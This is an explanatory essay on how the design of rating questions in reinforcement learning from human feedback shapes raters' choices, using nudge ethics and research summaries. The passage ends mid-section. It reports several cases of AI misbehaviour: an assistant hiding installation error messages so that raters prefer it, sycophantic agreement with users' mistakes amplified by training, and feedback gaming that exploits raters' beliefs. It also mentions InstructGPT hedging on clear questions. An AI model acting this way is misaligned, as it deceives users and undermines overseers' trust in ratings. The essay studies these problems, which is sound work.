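# Elicitation design and manipulation in AI systems that learn from human feedback

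## How systems learn from reported preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. It became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022. Developers use RLHF where a good result is easier to recognise than to define. Nobody can write a rule that picks out every helpful or tactful answer, but most people can look at two answers and choose one. RLHF depends on large numbers of these choices, and the way a developer asks for them affects what people choose.

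### From a click to a retrained system

Suppose a rater, someone whose judgments help to train a chatbot, sees a user's question about whether it is worth repairing a fifteen-year-old car whose gearbox has failed, along with two answers from the same chatbot. Answer A is a firm no, three sentences long. Answer B is longer, weighs the cost of the repair against the years the car probably has left, and leaves the decision open. The rater is instructed to "Choose the more helpful answer", picks A, and moves on to the next pair.

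Each choice a rater makes is stored as a question, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, usually with no record of the rater's reasons. The developer uses these records to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the ones raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this process in three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the first model against the reward model.

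A small group of people can have a large effect this way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT with about 40 contractors. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The last stage of training used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors. Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Developers can repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the newest system's answers, fitting a new reward model and training again.

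Christiano, Leike and colleagues had earlier used the same loop for video games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which had no obvious formula for scoring it.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. As Lambert explains, developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and get some of their comparisons from other AI models. How the latest systems divide the work between human and AI judges is not public. Many products also collect judgments from users through a thumbs-up button or a choice between two replies.

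### What the formula does with a choice

To turn choices into numbers, a developer has to assume something about how a person's reward function, the rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is, produces the person's choices. This assumption is the preference model. Several compete, but the usual one for chatbots is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and the expression on the right is the logistic function of the difference between them. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of choosing A, and the chance rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Because the chance depends only on the difference, adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change it. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

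In training, the developer knows the raters' choices and uses the formula in reverse to infer the rewards. The difference in reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's share to B's. Suppose 100 raters see the two answers about the car and split evenly. The ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the reward model learns to score the answers equally. Now the developer changes the instruction to "Choose the answer that would better help the user decide", and 73 raters pick A. The logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so the reward model learns to score A about one point higher. The raters still want the same things from a chatbot, but the new wording drew their attention to decisiveness, and the reward model is trained to score the resulting shift in choices as a difference in quality.

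Training can then enlarge the difference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of training that multiplies the odds of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training increases the odds of high-reward answers. Suppose a chatbot initially gives answers A and B equally often, and A's reward is one point higher. After training, it gives A 73% of the time if β is 1 and 95% of the time if β is 3. In the second case, a change of wording that moved 23 raters in 100 has nearly eliminated the open-ended answer.

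The 73% could also mean that 73 people firmly preferred A and 27 firmly preferred B, that all 100 were close to indifferent but leaned slightly towards A, or that many were guessing. The arithmetic is the same in each case. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, but this doesn't correct for wording that pushes everyone in the same direction.

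In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that learning from reported preferences rests on the usually unstated assumptions that each rater has a preference about the answers and that the task captures it. Some raters, for instance, form a preference only while answering. When the assumptions fail, a reward model can learn the effects of wording or order as though they were values. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable for many tasks, especially when one answer is clearly better, but expect more trouble with contested judgments, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral.

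### Report, belief and want

A report is what a rater says or clicks, and it may differ from what the rater believes or wants. An influence can change a rater's reports, beliefs or desires. The new instruction in the car example changed only the reports.

Reported preferences depend on raters' beliefs because raters judge what they can see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. In one run, the installation fails and the error appears on the screen. In another, it also fails, but the assistant hides the error. A user who takes a clean screen as a good sign will prefer the second run. The user wants working software in both cases and reports an honest opinion, but that opinion is wrong because it rests on a false belief about the installation.

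Lang and colleagues account for raters who may not see everything in a run by replacing the run's true value in the choice formula with the value the rater expects, given what the rater has seen. If the developer then trains in the ordinary way, as though raters saw everything, the system that scores best is the one whose work looks best to them, and it may do the work badly. The model generously assumes that raters choose sensibly given their beliefs. It also holds their true reward function fixed, so it leaves out any influence on what they want.

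People's preferences can also change. A person who talks to a flattering chatbot every day for a year might come to prefer flattery, and would then be accurately reporting a real preference. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists emotions, beliefs and preferences among the things a system trained on people's feedback could exploit. Other researchers have formally worked out when a system can score higher on its training objective by changing a person.

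The remedy depends on which of the three has changed. If the wording of a question has skewed the reports, the developer can reword it and compare the answers. Rewording won't help the user with the hidden error message, who will keep preferring the clean screen until someone shows them the log. If the want itself has changed, neither a new question nor more facts may bring back the old answer, and it is no longer obvious that the developer should try to.

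### Two sources of influence

Some of the influence on raters comes from the designer of the elicitation, who chooses the question, the instructions, the interface and whom to ask. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the labelling instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that the instructions, the paid setting and the identity of the employer had all influenced the preferences they collected. They also suspected that their instruction to reward "epistemic humility" had led InstructGPT to hedge sometimes when the answer was clear. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to know, although the researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They did not test their explanation by training a second model without the instruction, so it remains a suspicion, but it is consistent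 with how these systems learn. An instruction changes which answers raters prefer, the reward model learns those preferences, and the chatbot then hedges with users who never saw the instruction.

A designer can also influence raters on purpose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed the interface, the training people received and the wording of the question so that people's choices would better fit the algorithm's assumptions. They aimed to change how people turn their reward functions into choices without changing the reward functions themselves. In their view, RLHF judgments are more like survey answers than observations of stable preferences, so collecting them is a matter of survey design.

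The other source is the trained system itself. Raters judge its answers, so anything in those answers that affects raters can affect the score. Williams and colleagues attribute the problem to the objective, because a system trained to maximise a signal has an incentive to influence the source of that signal. This incentive need not involve a motive or a plan. Suppose a few of a chatbot's answers happen to leave out an awkward fact, and the raters, unaware of the fact, prefer those answers. The reward model learns to score such answers higher, and training makes them more common. The higher score for leaving out the fact is indistinguishable from a higher score for better work. Nobody at the company asked for this, but raters see more such answers in the next round, and the process can repeat.

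Repeating the loop corrects some errors. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting fresh comparisons during training kept their systems from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. If the reward model has misjudged what people like, people can correct it when they see the results, but only if they notice the error.

Shapira and colleagues work out the arithmetic for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Let p be the share of a chatbot's answers that agree with the mistake before this training. When training pushes only gently, the share changes by roughly

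β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

If 30% of answers initially agree with the mistake, β is 1 and agreement receives 0.2 points more reward on average, the share rises to about 34%. Stronger pressure can raise it much further. If the chatbot almost never agrees with the mistake initially, p is close to zero and the share barely changes. The reward gap comes from the raters, because the logistic formula turns even a modest preference for agreeable answers into a difference in reward. The underlying theorem covers any measurable feature of an answer, so omitting awkward facts would spread in the same way if raters favoured answers that did so.

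To see how often such a gap exists, the same researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored better, but reduced it on the rest, which were the majority. Optimising for approval therefore does not always make a chatbot less truthful. The percentages come from questions with a planted mistake, which are not a sample of ordinary conversation.

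Sycophancy of this kind may not change the rater at all. The agreeable answer gets a better rating because the rater already preferred agreement or shared the user's mistake. The hidden error message, by contrast, gives the rater a false belief. Both are feedback gaming, in which a system gets better ratings by influencing the rater's judgment instead of doing the task better, but they may be wrong for different reasons or to different degrees.

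A developer cannot avoid influencing raters by asking neutrally, because one answer has to come first on the screen and the instruction has to be worded somehow. If the instruction is vague, raters have to interpret it themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Since every elicitation influences the answer, influence alone cannot make an elicitation faulty. Telling raters to check the arithmetic before they choose will change their reports, and so will hiding the arithmetic errors from them, but hardly anyone would object to the instruction or defend the hiding. Much of what developers and their systems do falls between these two cases, and the question is which of those influences are faults, and why.

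## Tests for telling a nudge from manipulation

Governments faced a similar question before AI developers did. In 2008 the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein published *Nudge*, a book urging policymakers to change people's behaviour by presenting options differently. For example, a cafeteria can put fruit at eye level and cake on a lower shelf, still within reach. Thaler and Sunstein thought such changes could make people healthier and wealthier without bans or taxes. Critics called this manipulation. Philosophers have since developed several tests for whether a particular nudge is manipulative, and most of them apply to asking raters for their judgments. Throughout, it matters that a rater's choice, unlike a diner's, helps decide what a chatbot will tell other people.

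### What counts as a nudge, and who answers for it

Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any aspect of choice architecture (the way options are presented to people) that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing economic incentives. Hansen and Jespersen (2013) point out in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that this definition, read literally, would count a 10,000-volt electric shock as a nudge, because a shock is not an economic incentive. They prefer Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch's version, which also excludes anything that makes an option appreciably more time-consuming, troublesome or subject to social sanctions.

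On this definition, pre-selecting an answer on a rating form is a nudge. Paying raters extra to choose answer A is not, because it is an incentive, and neither is removing answer B, because it leaves them no choice. Schmidt and Engelen (2020), in *The ethics of nudging*, also exclude merely providing information, which policymakers did long before anyone spoke of nudges and which doesn't raise the same ethical worries. So telling raters that an answer contains an arithmetic error is not a nudge, but putting the correct answer first so that more of them choose it is.

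Calling an influence manipulation is usually an accusation, whereas calling it a nudge describes its method. Manipulation is neither rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons, nor coercion, which leaves the person no acceptable alternative, but philosophers disagree about the rest of the definition. Some think manipulation is wrong because it is hidden or deceptive, others because it bypasses a person's reason, and others also count certain kinds of pressure. Instead of choosing a definition, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, collected the reasons philosophers give for objecting to an influence. They grouped these under secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity, which means advancing someone else's interests over those of the person influenced. They treat influence as acceptable unless it has some property that makes it wrong, and they concede that their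 categories overlap. Harm and privacy matter, but they do little to separate nudges from manipulation, because a robber harms people without manipulating them, and stolen personal data makes manipulation easier without being manipulation itself.

Thaler and Sunstein's general reply to their critics is that nobody can design a neutral cafeteria. Some food has to be at eye level, and whatever is there will sell better. Since every arrangement influences people, they argue, opposition to nudging is "a literal non-starter". A developer could make the same argument about a rating form.

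Hansen and Jespersen answer that this ignores intention. Everyone dies eventually, but that doesn't justify killing anyone. Likewise, the fact that shelves always affect what people eat doesn't excuse someone who rearranges them to change what people eat. That person is responsible for the result in a way that a carpenter who happened to build a low shelf is not. Hansen and Jespersen therefore reserve the word "nudge" for deliberate attempts to influence behaviour. Their emphasis on intention fits a company that designs a rating form better than it fits a trained system that influences raters without anyone having planned it. Opinions differ on whether manipulation requires intention.

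Schmidt and Engelen accept that deliberate nudges raise ethical problems that accidental influences do not, but add that removing a government's nudge often leaves people with an arrangement that a company designed just as deliberately, for its own purposes. Even so, arrangements are not all equal. Hansen and Jespersen give the example of ballot papers that list the candidates in random order. When raters compare two answers, a developer can likewise show each answer first to half of them. Every rater still sees one answer before the other, but neither answer benefits overall from being seen first.

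### Transparency of purpose and method

Thaler and Sunstein's main safeguard is the publicity principle, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. It says that a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly. They defend the principle on practical grounds, because exposure would embarrass the government, and on moral grounds, because a government that violates it treats its citizens as tools.

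The principle demands very little, because a government can be willing to explain itself without ever telling anyone anything. Thaler and Sunstein noticed a further problem, which is that a government could announce in advance that it would use subliminal advertising and defend the policy openly. They still objected, because people can't see the hidden messages and so can't monitor them. But as Hansen and Jespersen reply, that standard would also condemn nudges that Thaler and Sunstein like. Stripes on the road before a dangerous curve on Chicago's Lake Shore Drive make drivers feel that they are speeding up, and they slow down without working out why. A designer who knows that such details matter would have to either neglect them, leaving drivers worse off, or break the rule.

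Hansen and Jespersen's own test is whether the person being nudged could reasonably be expected to recognise both the intention behind the nudge and how it works. A person may recognise one without the other. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues describe someone who knows that a social media feed is designed to keep people on the site, but doesn't realise that it does so by recommending posts increasingly sympathetic to a conspiracy theory. Similarly, a rater may know that a company wants more decisive answers but not that it has reworded the instructions to get them.

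It also matters whether people know about a general policy or about the case in front of them. Hausman and Welch want governments to inform people of efforts to exploit their "decision-making foibles", which a general announcement might achieve. The philosopher Luc Bovens sets a stricter standard, that a watchful person should be able to recognise each interference. On a rating platform, a line in the contract saying that the company tests different layouts would tell raters about the policy, but it would do little to help a rater on the four-hundredth comparison of the day notice that one answer is already ticked.

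De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, show that a "transparent" nudge can also mean one that the designer would be willing to disclose, one that the designer has disclosed, one that the person could easily find out about, or one that the person actually knows about. A person may also know some facts about a nudge but not others. Most diners know that the fruit is at eye level, but not that its position affects what people choose or that someone put it there for that reason.

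Hansen and Jespersen combine transparency with a distinction from psychology between automatic thinking, which is fast and effortless, and reflective thinking, which is slow and deliberate. They hold that every nudge acts on automatic thinking, but some do so to affect a deliberate choice, while others change behaviour that people never deliberate about. Together, the two distinctions give four kinds of nudge, with different duties for the designer.

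| | The person can recognise the purpose and method | The person cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Reflective choice** | The words "look right" on a London street. The designer answers only for a mild disturbance. | A doctor's subtle framing of risks to steer a patient towards a treatment. The designer should generally refrain unless the patient consents to this particular use. |
| **Automatic behaviour** | Relaxing music while passengers board a plane. The designer answers for the effects, must be ready to defend the nudge publicly and should make it easy to complain. | Smaller plates in a cafeteria, to make people eat less. The designer should actively tell people what is happening and why, and possibly get their general consent. |

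Hansen and Jespersen object more strongly to hidden influences on reflective choice than to hidden influences on automatic behaviour, even though the person has no part in the latter. When a doctor steers a patient by framing the risks, the patient deliberates, decides and then bears responsibility for a decision that the doctor arranged. The only exception they suggest is getting people to obey important laws that protect others from direct harm. By this reasoning, a hidden influence on raters is serious because the developer asks for their considered judgment and then treats the result as theirs.

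Transparency doesn't end the designer's responsibility either. Road planners in Philadelphia painted illusions of speed bumps on a half-mile stretch of road, and average speeds fell from 38 to 23 miles an hour within a month. Drivers could see the trick as soon as they passed over it. But drivers who took the road regularly might learn to ignore things that looked like speed bumps, including real ones, and Hansen and Jespersen hold the planners responsible for that too.

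The lines between the grid's categories are sometimes unclear, as its authors admit. They class a printer's default of double-sided printing as transparent, because people notice the printed page, but a default that registers people as organ donors as hidden, because few people have thought about what such defaults do. Schmidt and Engelen warn that the division between two kinds of thinking is controversial and probably too simple. What a person can recognise also depends on the person. De Marco and Douglas remark that Sunstein would easily spot a nudge in a cafeteria. Similarly, an experienced rater may notice that a form is steering their answers when a new rater would not.

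### What disclosure does to a nudge

Bovens wrote that the techniques behind nudges "work best in the dark". If he were right, a designer would have to choose between honesty and effectiveness, and people might be going along with nudges only because they don't notice them. Researchers have tested his claim, mostly with defaults. In a typical experiment, everyone sees a form with one option already selected, such as giving part of a payment to charity. Some participants also read a message about the preselection, and the researchers compare the two groups' choices.

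*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviewed these experiments and found that disclosure usually made no significant difference. Only one study of defaults with real consequences reported that disclosure weakened the nudge, with the share of participants who donated some of a 50-cent bonus falling from 62% to 50%. A few studies found that at least one disclosure message made people more likely to go along with the nudge. In a summary of 87 tests posted by the University of Pennsylvania, transparency helped in 38% of cases and had no effect in 60%. Explaining how a nudge worked was the only kind of disclosure that seemed to make it significantly more effective.

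*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications and found that transparency had a medium-sized positive effect on behaviour. The effect was no longer significant among the few studies that included a group without any nudge, which researchers need to measure how much the nudge itself changes behaviour. Defaults made up 88% of the effects, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory.

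These results count against Bovens on defaults, but they don't establish that people who comply after a disclosure have understood and accepted the nudge. In several of the studies that Michaelsen reviewed, only about half the participants, or fewer, could correctly answer simple multiple-choice questions about the disclosure. In two experiments, around a third of participants noticed without help that an option was preselected, and almost 60% noticed when a message pointed it out. The groups without a disclosure weren't always unaware of the nudge, either. In one study of students, 71% noticed a default that nobody had mentioned, and most of those recognised it as an attempt to influence them.

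A disclosure can also be a nudge itself. Michaelsen cites an experiment in which disclosing a default had a separate effect on behaviour, nominally larger than that of the default. Participants may have been responding to the message's tone, or to the fact that someone had taken the trouble to write it.

None of this is direct evidence about people who rate chatbots, but it suggests that a developer has little to lose by disclosing a default, and should check whether raters understood the notice. Telling them beforehand is probably better. In two of the experiments, people thought worse of the designer when they learned about a nudge after it had been used on them, while some studies of advance disclosure found no such effect.

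### How easily a person can resist

Hansen and Jespersen consider it too hasty to defend nudging with the common argument that people remain free to do something else. People can still take the cake or untick a pre-ticked box with one click, but designers use nudges exactly where people tend not to act on their considered preferences. It is inconsistent to justify a nudge by saying that people are inattentive and then defend it by saying that an attentive person could refuse.

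Many philosophers respond that a nudge should be easy to resist in practice. Some of them argue that it must therefore be transparent, because people can't easily resist an influence unless they can easily become aware of it, and can't easily become aware of it unless it is transparent. In Yashar Saghai's influential definition, people can easily resist an influence if they have the capacity to notice the pressure and to inhibit the impulse it triggers, and if nothing seriously interferes with their using those capacities.

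De Marco and Douglas think that a person can easily resist a nudge without being aware of it. They imagine a chief executive, Giovanni, who wants his staff to buy the expensive, unhealthy snacks in the company cafeteria and secretly has them placed at eye level. Jacob, who has avoided unhealthy food for years because he wants an athletic body, looks past the snacks and buys something healthier. He doesn't know that anyone arranged the shelves to influence him, and he couldn't easily have found out. Yet he seems to have resisted the nudge easily.

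Perhaps Jacob didn't resist anything, because the snacks never tempted him. De Marco and Douglas therefore add Liliana, who is on a diet and does feel tempted, partly because of where the snacks are. She reminds herself why she is dieting and walks on. Someone might object that she has resisted only the temptation, and that resisting the nudge would mean cancelling its effect on her desires. In a version that avoids this objection, Liliana, still unaware of Giovanni's plan, imagines that the chocolate pudding is mud and stops wanting it.

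A critic could say that resisting a nudge means intending to defy it, which would require knowing about it. De Marco and Douglas reply that resistance in this narrow sense has little moral importance. Suppose a cafeteria promotes healthy food, and a customer who hasn't noticed the promotion easily picks the cake, for her own reasons and after thinking about the choice normally. It would be strange to call the nudge seriously objectionable because she didn't know about it and so couldn't defy it on purpose.

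They also describe how transparency might make resistance harder. For example, if an employer enrols its staff in a pension scheme by default and explains that it did so to increase their savings, some employees may take the explanation as expert advice and become less willing to opt out. A rater could respond the same way if told that the company's specialists had preselected the better answer.

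Their argument separates the two tests, but Jacob and Liliana both knew what they wanted before they reached the shelf, an advantage that raters often lack. A rater comparing two unfamiliar answers may form a preference only while responding, as Ghafouri and colleagues observed, and so have no settled view to fall back on. Knowing about the influence may matter more to that rater than it does to Jacob.

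Resistibility also protects individual raters better than it protects the data, because a nudge that most of them resist easily can still change the trained model considerably. Schmidt and Engelen note that a cafeteria nudge would count as a success if it raised apple consumption by 10%, and they take such modest effects as a sign that most nudges are easy to resist. Suppose that 100 raters would split evenly between answers A and B, and that ticking A in advance moves ten of them from B to A. The split is now 60 to 40, so the reward model learns to score A about 0.4 points higher than B. In the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues describe, with β at 3, a chatbot that used to give A half the time will then give it 77% of the time.

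### What can be undone afterwards

Writers on nudging tend to treat reversibility as part of resistibility. Hansen and Jespersen mention it only in a footnote, noting that Riccardo Rebonato, a critic of Thaler and Sunstein, used the term in discussing whether people can really choose otherwise. The two should be kept apart because a person may be free to refuse beforehand but unable to go back later. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2023) describes a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation for throat cancer. She could say that four in five comparable patients are free of cancer for at least five years, or that one in five still have it. The patient can refuse under either description, but if the more hopeful wording persuades him to have the operation, he can't undo it later.

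When an AI system learns from human feedback, someone might want to undo a rater's report, an influence on the rater, or the effect on the trained system. The report is the easiest to undo, since a form can let the rater change an answer. An influence on the rater may last longer, just as drivers who learn to ignore painted speed bumps might keep ignoring speed bumps after the city removes the paint. Once a developer has used a comparison to train a reward model, and used that model to train a chatbot, deleting the comparison changes neither model. The developer would have to identify the comparisons at fault and train both models again without them. The rater, who has usually finished working by then, can't do any of this.

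Reversibility is a weak test for manipulation, because a teacher can permanently change a student's mind without manipulating them, and a liar who confesses five minutes later may still have manipulated someone. Reversibility is more useful for deciding how careful a designer should be. A questionable default needs less scrutiny in a small pilot study whose data will be thrown away than in the final round of training for a product that millions of people use. If an influence has changed what people want, they may see nothing to undo, so their later approval is hard to interpret.

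### Whether the influence works through reasons

An influence that is disclosed, resistible and reversible may still seem disrespectful if it relies on people not thinking properly. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron complained that he would rather become a better chooser than have someone take advantage of his "current thoughtlessness", even for his own good. Many accounts of manipulation start from a similar idea, that it bypasses or corrupts a person's reason. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues give examples that would be easy to reproduce on a rating form or in a chatbot's answer: burying the relevant facts in irrelevant ones, repeating a claim until it sounds true, appealing to fear, or mentioning a number that anchors a person's estimate.

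Secrecy and the bypassing of reason often go together, because people are less likely to examine an influence they don't know about, but each can occur without the other. A frightening picture on a cigarette packet is open about its purpose and works largely through emotion. In Lang and colleagues' example, the assistant hid the error message, and the user may have reasoned impeccably from the resulting false premise. An account of manipulation therefore has to include deception as well as the bypassing of reason.

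The philosopher Neil Levy denies that nudges generally bypass reason. As Parmer reconstructs his argument, reasoning is responding appropriately to considerations that stand out. Any psychological mechanism with that function is a reasoning mechanism, even if it works quickly and unconsciously. Nudges act on such mechanisms by making considerations stand out, so nudging people is a way of offering them reasons. This is plausible for some defaults, such as a pension fund's preselected plan, which a customer may sensibly take as a recommendation.

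Advertising is a harder case for Levy. A tobacco company can draw attention to the fact that attractive people smoke, but that is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy says that the mechanism misfires in such cases. Parmer, who sympathises with the argument, objects that this explains little until Levy says more about what the mechanism is and what it does when it works properly. Otherwise, people risk using "misfiring" as a label for any nudge they disapprove of.

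Parmer's own approach is to look at the rules of thumb that nudges bring into use, such as taking the first option that is good enough, or leaving things as they are when you don't know enough to make an informed choice. On Parmer's account, a feature of a situation is a nudge if it makes it possible for someone to decide by a rule like this. Parmer then sets two conditions for whether a person who uses the rule is reasoning well.

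The rule has to suit the situation. Nobody has the time or memory to weigh every relevant consideration, and simple rules can do surprisingly well. In some conditions, counting the points for and against an option predicts its quality better than multiple regression, a standard statistical method for estimating how much weight each point deserves. Thaler and Sunstein were more critical of rules of thumb, comparing people who rely on them to Homer Simpson.

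The person must also be able to drop the rule when there is reason to. Someone who plans to make peanut brittle should normally buy peanuts, but not if her mother is coming to stay and has a severe peanut allergy. Similarly, a customer who suspects that a cafeteria has hidden the best food at the back should stop taking the first acceptable dish. Parmer points out that nobody seems to have directly tested whether contrary reasons do stop people from following a nudge. If they did not, the case against nudging would be much stronger.

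Ballot papers show how a nudge can fail. Candidates at the top of the list often get a small advantage. If this is because some voters simply pick the first name, those voters are following a rule that is arbitrary by their own standards, since they would probably deny that being listed first is a reason to vote for someone. The rule would still be arbitrary if better candidates happened to come first more often. A rater who picks whichever answer is on the left is also following an arbitrary rule, but one who stops reading at the first satisfactory answer has at least judged that it is satisfactory.

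### Whose ends the influence serves

Parmer thinks a nudge can pass this test and still be manipulative. For example, a grocer puts high-profit snacks by the entrance and better, low-profit snacks at about the same price near the tills. Many customers take the first snack that looks good enough by their own standards, and would have kept looking if they had seen a reason to. They have reasoned well, and the grocer was counting on that, but the arrangement serves the grocer and leaves them with a worse snack than they could have had.

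The grocer could reply that the customers got something they were content with, and that everyone knows shops try to make money. That is a fair answer to a charge of secrecy, but it doesn't address Parmer's complaint that the grocer used his customers' good sense to steer them towards his own ends. A chatbot company could do much the same by offering users two replies and always putting the one that costs less to produce on top. Users who settle for the first adequate reply would be behaving reasonably, and the company would record their choices as a preference for the cheaper one.

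Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues describe the wrong in such cases as advancing someone else's interests over those of the person influenced, even if the influencer doesn't profit and the person isn't worse off in absolute terms. Taken strictly, this would condemn some acceptable influence. Schmidt and Engelen point out that many nudges are meant to benefit other people, such as those that encourage recycling, organ donation or safer driving. An employer's interests also differ from those of its staff, and paying a salary isn't manipulation. A contractor who has agreed to apply a company's guidelines knowingly serves the company's ends for money, while a member of the public who clicks a thumbs-up button has agreed to much less.

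When the people being influenced are raters, a test should also consider those who later use the chatbot, because an influence may serve the developer at the users' expense while leaving the rater no worse off. For example, if a form steers contractors towards flattering answers, the contractors are no worse off, but a user who relies on the flattery might be.

Thaler and Sunstein's standard is that a nudge should serve people's interests "as judged by themselves". Hansen and Jespersen accept this as a guide but warn that people may not have thought much about what they prefer, and that their answers can depend on how they are asked. This is a practical difficulty for most policymakers, but it brings the standard close to circularity for a developer who relies on reported preferences, because the developer learns what people want through the same questions whose influence is in doubt.

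### Five questions for any case

A bad answer to one of these questions doesn't prove manipulation, but it still counts against the design even if the answers to four others are good. The questions can be tried on two simple cases: an instruction telling raters to check the arithmetic, and an assistant that hides its error messages.

- Does the person know? Raters can see what the instruction is for and how it works. The user doesn't know that there is an error to look for.
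- Can they resist? A rater can skip the arithmetic. The user could search the log, but has no reason to.
- Can it be undone? The user can correct the rating after seeing the error, although a chatbot already trained on it will stay as it is until the developer retrains it. The same is true of ratings that follow a badly written instruction.
- Does it work through their reasons? The instruction gives raters a relevant consideration to weigh. The blank screen gives the user a false one.
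- Whose ends does it serve? Raters, developers and later users all have an interest in correct sums. Hiding the error improves the assistant's score and leaves the user with software that doesn't work.

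## Training people to answer as the algorithm assumes

Telling raters to check the arithmetic helps them apply a standard they already hold. A developer may also want raters to apply a different standard, so that their answers fit the algorithm's preference model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in five experiments, reported in the 2026 version of their paper. The researchers had told participants what to want, which makes the experiments unusually good for testing their claim that they changed only how people express their wants.

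### Two ways to judge the same path

The subjects compared short paths that a delivery van took across a grid. In a simplified version of the game, each move costs 1 point, each coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. The van starts five moves from the goal and makes three moves. On path L it picks up two coins but ends six moves from the goal. On path R it picks up no coins and ends two moves away. No other coins are worth collecting.

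Partial return is the sum of the rewards along a path. Regret is how far the path falls short of the best available decisions. It equals the best total the van could have achieved from the start, which is 50 − 5 = 45, minus the best total it can still achieve after the three moves.

| | Path L | Path R |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best that can follow | 50 − 6 = 44 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
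| Best possible final total | 43 | 45 |
| Regret | 45 − 43 = 2 | 45 − 45 = 0 |

L is ahead by 2 points on partial return, and R is ahead by 2 points on regret. Under the logistic formula, a 2-point lead means that people choose the leading option about 88% of the time, so a developer who assumes partial return will expect them to choose L that often, while one who assumes regret will expect the same for R. People who want the same things from the van can therefore give opposite reports, depending on whether they judge what it has earned or how well it has driven.

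The two models disagree here because the paths stop early. If both paths began at the same place and continued to the end, the one with the higher total would also have the lower regret. For the same reason, the distinction matters little for most chatbots, whose developers treat a whole answer as a single step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect it to matter more when people judge part of a longer job. Someone reviewing an AI agent's first hour on a software project, for example, could give credit for the features it has finished or for the state of the code.

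A third measure, change in expected return, adds the rewards so far to the best expected total from where the van ends, then subtracts the best expected total from where it started. When every move has a certain result, this is regret with the sign reversed. The two measures differ when luck is involved. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision even if the ticket wins, so buying a winning ticket scores badly on regret but well on change in expected return.

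Developers usually assume that people judge by partial return. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed the regret model and found that it predicted people's choices better. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), the same group examined what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return. The algorithm learns how each move compares with the best alternative and treats that comparison as the move's reward.

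Switching to the regret model would make a reward function harder to learn, because the algorithm would have to keep estimating the best possible continuation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that even a perfect model of how people choose might be impractical to learn from. They therefore kept the algorithm's existing assumption about how people choose and tried to get people to answer in line with it.

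### Numbers, lessons and questions

Every subject first learned the rewards by driving the van around practice maps. The real game also had brick roads, which took off extra points, and sheep, which ended the trip with a loss of 50 points. The learning algorithm received only the subjects' choices, so the researchers could compare the rewards it inferred with the ones they had taught.

In the first experiment, each person compared 35 to 50 pairs of paths and answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" While choosing, 39 people saw each path's partial return, labelled "score", 43 saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and a control group of 42 saw neither. All of them had already seen both figures while learning the game, and nobody told them to use the figures when choosing. Each display moved choices strongly towards the intended model.

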